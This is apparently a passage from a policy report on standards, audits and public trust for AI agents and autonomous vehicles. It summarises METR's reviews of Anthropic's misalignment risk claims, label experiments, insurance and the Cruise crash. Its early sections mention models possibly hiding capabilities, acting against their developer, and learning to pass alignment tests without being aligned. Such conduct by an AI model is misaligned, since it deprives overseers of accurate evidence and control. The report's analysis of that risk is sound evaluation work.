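METR's work on Anthropic shows what an assessor can conclude without an agreed threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on the danger that its models might act against the company's intentions in high-stakes settings. The argument resembles a safety case and consists of eight claims. The main ones are that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low, that severe unnoticed misbehaviour is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm.

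Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, but acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating. This rating left more room for judgment than a brake test, where careful engineers would usually agree on whether the car stops within the permitted distance.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked under older terms than METR's embedded team. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions.

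Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

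Jurkovic and colleagues had no published criterion for passing or failing each claim, so they had to say how convincing they found the argument, and readers have to decide how much weight a "best guess" deserves. The review is still more useful than a simple pass, because a company planning to release a much more capable model could learn from it that the main reason for the favourable verdict might no longer apply.

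A threshold is less useful when the company that has to meet it also writes it. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for when AI automates much of its research, and the August report lists a change to that threshold among its updates. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Under an outside standard, a third party could at least have specified how to measure whether a model had crossed it.

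Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's reviews are not yet repeatable. Another group with the same documents might reach a different best guess, and nobody could show which group was wrong. There is also no agreed test yet that an accreditation body could watch these assessors perform.

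### NIST's work and other drafts

NIST, the American standards institute, has begun work on AI agents, mostly on security. The steps below are early, and none of these texts sets a pass mark for an agent's behaviour.

| Text or programme | Date | Scope | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST control overlays | August 2025 | Security controls for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents | Concept paper |
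| NIST request for information | January 2026 | Threats particular to agents, and ways to measure and limit them | Questions to the public, with comments due in March 2026 |
| NIST paper on agent identity | February 2026 | How to identify an agent, control what it may do and log its actions | Concept paper, with comments due in April 2026 |
| NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | Industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity | Programme |
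| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | January 2026 | Limits on agents' tools and data, and human approval at important points | Voluntary guidance |

The paper on identity deals with a problem that existing methods can partly solve. If the workshop agent orders 10,000 bearings, the supplier and the workshop both need to know which agent placed the order, on whose authority, and whether that authority covered the amount. Engineers can adapt the standard protocols that web services already use to grant limited permissions. A tester could then check whether an agent with a €500 limit can get round it.

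An agent can stay within all its permissions and still make a bad decision, such as ordering bearings the workshop doesn't need. NIST raises this problem in its request for information, where it asks about agents that pursue the wrong objective without any attacker involved. But finding a common measure for such failures is much harder than checking a spending limit.

Singapore's framework comes closest to defining how much independence an agent should have, though it leaves companies to set most of the limits themselves. It advises them to decide beforehand which tools and data an agent may use and to require human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. A workshop, for example, could let its agent compare prices freely but require a person to approve a five-year supply contract.

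### Whether committees can keep up

Some people doubt that a committee can write a useful standard for technology that changes this fast. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of software task an AI agent could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The EU took 41 months to go from its request to its first cited standard. At METR's rate, task length would have grown nearly 60-fold in that time, so a test that was demanding at the start might be trivial by the end.

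The speed of the technology explains only part of the European delay. Quality management changes slowly, yet its standard was cited almost 18 months after the original deadline for the full set. Much of what a standard for agents could cover also changes slowly. When the next model arrives, people will still need to identify an agent, limit its spending, record its actions and stop it. A committee could settle these requirements now and set the difficulty of the test tasks in a list that it updates every few months.

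That would leave out how to tell whether a very capable agent would work against the people in charge of it, a question METR struggled with. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing and verification puts "the cart before the horse". Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure this danger. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Companies' safety claims are often too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute.

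Cotra still wants shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and between countries, but first wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence. Competitors could then copy methods that work, scientists outside the companies could challenge the conclusions, and readers could tell a thorough evaluator from a lenient one. This resembles what happened with the Australian reef robots, where officials learned from early cases before anyone wrote the code of practice, except that Cotra wants the lessons made public.

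Publishing the evidence is the difficult part of an audit. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors had extensive access and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, since faster progress elsewhere could add to the danger. But a committee trying to turn METR's conclusions into a threshold would have to work without the redacted evidence.

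## Whether missing standards reduce trust

Audits of AI companies are meant partly to give outsiders a reason to trust systems they cannot inspect. People mean different things by trust. For a regulator, it means expecting an applicant to supply honest and complete evidence. For a buyer or insurer, it means expecting a product to work without causing expensive losses. For the public, it means being willing to ride in or work beside the technology. A standard could help a regulator by making evidence comparable, an insurer by sorting products into risk classes, and the public by putting a familiar mark on the product.

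*Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains*, Assaad's brief on a 2024 workshop in Australia, defines trust as confidence that a system will be reliable when used as intended. People who trust a system too much may miss its errors, and those who trust it too little may ignore it when it is right. Trust is well founded when it matches the system's actual reliability. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) adds that distrust can be the right response, for instance when relying on a system conflicts with a person's autonomy or justified interests. Raising trust is therefore a poor goal for a standard unless the product deserves it.

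Suppose half the delivery robots on sale are safe. If a certification test passes 90 percent of the safe ones and 5 percent of the unsafe ones, about 95 percent of certified robots are safe, and a buyer has good reason to trust the certificate. If certification depends only on paperwork that careful and careless makers complete equally well, a certified robot is still as likely to be unsafe as safe, even though its certificate could look identical to a customer.

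### Experiments with certification labels

Labels raised trust in experiments reported in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) and *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026). Labels had no measurable effect on trust in a test reported in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025). *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) compared two descriptions of driving assistance, neither of which involved a certificate.

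| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski et al. | 302, representative of Switzerland by age and gender | The same people's ratings before and after they learned of a label | Up 9.1 points out of 100 for high-stakes uses and 6.6 for low-stakes uses |
| de Almeida and colleagues, first study | 128, mostly in Germany | AI for screening job applications, with or without a label | Trust in its competence up 0.95 on a seven-point scale |
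| Same, second study | 232, mostly in Germany | No label, a simple label or a detailed one | Up 2.06 with the simple label and 2.63 with the detailed one |
| Same, third study | 846, mostly in Britain | Labelled systems or systems described as having no label | 5.06 with a label, 4.27 without |
| Pfeuffer | 100 German speakers | Smart fridges and voice assistants with red, yellow, green or no labels | Rose with the level on the label |
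| Tausch and colleagues | 520 in Germany | An automated investment adviser with no assurance, a certificate or a mathematical proof | 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 out of 5, a difference that chance could explain |
| Dorsch and Deroy | 478 online | Driving assistance called "trustworthy" or "reliable" | No significant change in general trust |

In the Swiss survey, trust and willingness to use rose by between about a quarter and a half of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. The survey had no separate control group, and participants who rate the same system again after reading about a label may guess what the researchers expect. De Almeida and colleagues avoided this by assigning people to groups at random. Their third study is the most useful because it was the largest and drew on a sample chosen to resemble the British population. The effect was about two-thirds of a standard deviation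 and was similar for job applications and music recommendations.

Wording may partly explain why De Almeida and colleagues' results differ from those of Tausch and colleagues. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had verified the labelled system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Tausch and colleagues told theirs that the certificate covered standards and processes but did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. Tausch and colleagues suggest other reasons for finding no effect, including that participants may not have noticed or understood the information and had no real money at stake. But if the warning mattered, accurately describing what a certificate covers may make it much less appealing.

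Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust*, found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems, but that trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) also cared about the issuer's credibility and had mixed views on companies certifying themselves. A new standard from an unfamiliar committee might therefore do little for public trust at first, even if its tests are good.

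These findings do not show that the added trust was well founded. Pfeuffer assigned the coloured labels to imaginary products at random and set no formal criteria for each colour, yet people's trust still depended on the colour. The label in the Swiss study had real audit criteria, such as security and data protection, but interviewees noticed that it did not measure the AI's accuracy. Some warned that it could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 interviewees had understood "fair user interaction", one of the label's four headings, as intended.

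The experiments also differ slightly from the case of a missing standard. In de Almeida and colleagues' third study, participants knew that labels existed and read that the unlabelled system did not have one. People who also rated a labelled system trusted the competence of an unlabelled one about 0.3 points less than people who saw no labelled system. A product can therefore lose trust when its competitor gains a certificate, but no competitor has a certificate where no standard exists.

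In Pfeuffer's study, participants rated unlabelled products about the same as those with the middle label. If buyers likewise treat every uncertified robot as average, they will trust the worst ones too much and the best ones too little. A missing standard would then make trust less accurate without necessarily reducing it overall.

### What people say they want

Surveys show strong support for rules. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025, about 70 percent thought AI needed regulation and 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems. These results do not show how much the 46 percent would rise if governments regulated AI. In Scharowski et al.'s survey, 63 percent of respondents said they would prefer a label in the high-stakes case they had chosen, such as medical diagnosis or a loan decision.

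Survey respondents can ask for another safeguard without giving anything up. When people make a real choice, they also weigh price, convenience and the alternatives, and they may not look for a certificate at all. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71 percent of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. In their own experiment, people entrusted an average of €54,000 of an imaginary €100,000 to the certified adviser and €52,000 to the one with no assurance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the money was imaginary, the experiment is only a slightly better guide to behaviour than the survey.

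Pfeuffer cites research in which users often assumed, without good reason, that safeguards were in place for AI in health care and recruitment. A missing standard cannot lower the trust of people who believe it exists. Learning that it is missing might lower their trust, in some cases rightly.

### Experience counts for more than certificates

Tausch and colleagues next told half the participants that their investments had gained 10 percent a year over five years, and the other half that theirs had lost 3 percent. Trust differed between the two groups by 1.25 standard deviations, far more than the effect of any certificate. The researchers had told participants that market conditions contributed to the result, so people were partly judging the adviser on luck.

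In a further experiment, 644 participants worked with an AI that identified bacterial infestations, according to OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of the research. Before they started, those with a certified system trusted it about 11 percent more and were about 5 percent less vigilant. After they had used it, its reliability mattered most. A certified system that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one did, which indirectly reduced their trust. One benefit of certification was that people with an unreliable system were more likely to follow its advice when that advice was correct.

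The drop in vigilance matters for machines that rely on a person as backup. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) warns that people who overestimate a system may supervise it less carefully. If a certificate leads a remote operator to watch the screen less closely, the operation could become more dangerous even though the machine has not changed. People may also read more into a certificate than it covers. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal for online shops that covered business and security practices but led customers to expect better products. A buyer could make the same mistake with an ISO/IEC 42001 management certificate.

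Experience is a better guide to common faults than to rare ones. A passenger who has taken 100 robotaxi rides without a crash may feel confident, but by the formula for failure-free trials, those rides are compatible with a crash rate as high as one in 33 rides. No passenger could ride often enough to learn whether a robotaxi is safer than a careful driver. The best trust-related reason to want a standard is that an assessor with data from the whole fleet can detect differences that no passenger would notice.

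### Insurers and buyers

Insurers have more reason than survey respondents to judge risk accurately, because they lose money when they get it wrong. In December 2024 Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re published a study of liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. They found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, where human drivers would have been expected to generate about 78 and 26. Two injury claims are too few to give a precise rate, but even an underlying average of six would be far below 26. Waymo helped to write the study, so it was not independent, but it does show that an insurer with enough claims data can assess driverless cars without a federal standard for how well they drive.

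A maker of a new robot has no such record. With a standard, an insurer could see which of these products have passed the same tests and could require the owner to keep the certificate valid. Topcu and colleagues complained that insurance was unavailable but gave no figures for refused applications or higher premiums.

Some insurers have reduced their exposure to AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced a clause for several kinds of liability policy that excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI. The missing standards may have contributed to this, but insurers also worry that a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. Certifying each customer's system would not remove that danger if all the systems used the same model.

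The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched in 2025, wrote its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and offers insurance alongside it. This is fairly direct evidence that at least one insurance seller wanted a standard before it would cover agents. But the company has a commercial interest in promoting the standard, and its losses over several years will be a better test of whether AIUC-1 identifies safer agents.

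There is less evidence about other buyers. Lisinska (2021), in *Autonomous vehicles*, reports that Britain's industry for uncrewed surface vessels was less developed than its industries for driverless cars and drones. Many people attributed this partly to uncertainty over whether the law required someone aboard. That is a gap in the law more than in technical standards, and the review does not estimate how many sales the industry lost because of it.

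### The Cruise collision

Regulators rarely publish how much they trust an applicant, so their decisions after an accident are some of the best evidence of that trust. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

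California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, the video that Cruise showed officials the day after the crash ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later reported that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but had not told the officials about the dragging.

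A standard for automated driving would probably not have prevented the car's first impact with the pedestrian, which came moments after another driver hit her. It might have prevented the dragging if it had required a test with a dummy trapped under the car, but the committee writing it would have had to think of that case in advance. A simpler rule that a car must clear the lane after a collision could have encouraged the movement that injured her further. UL 4600, which includes prompts about overlooked hazards, was already available but voluntary. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a crash.

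A technical standard would not have made Cruise disclose the dragging, because a federal order already required companies to report such crashes. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete reports. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

Waymo operated in the same city as Cruise, also without a federal performance standard, but kept its permits and in March 2024 received state approval to extend its paid service to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula. The missing standard alone therefore cannot explain why California stopped trusting Cruise. The state's distrust was reasonably well founded, since it rested on both a dangerous manoeuvre and Cruise's conduct afterwards.

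A standard might have made more difference to Cruise's return. The department told Cruise how to apply to have its permits reinstated, but set no time limit and said the company had to meet the requirements to the department's satisfaction. A published test for behaviour after a collision would have given both sides a definite requirement to check. Cruise would still have had to persuade officials that it would report the next failure in full. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business before Cruise had regained its driverless permits.
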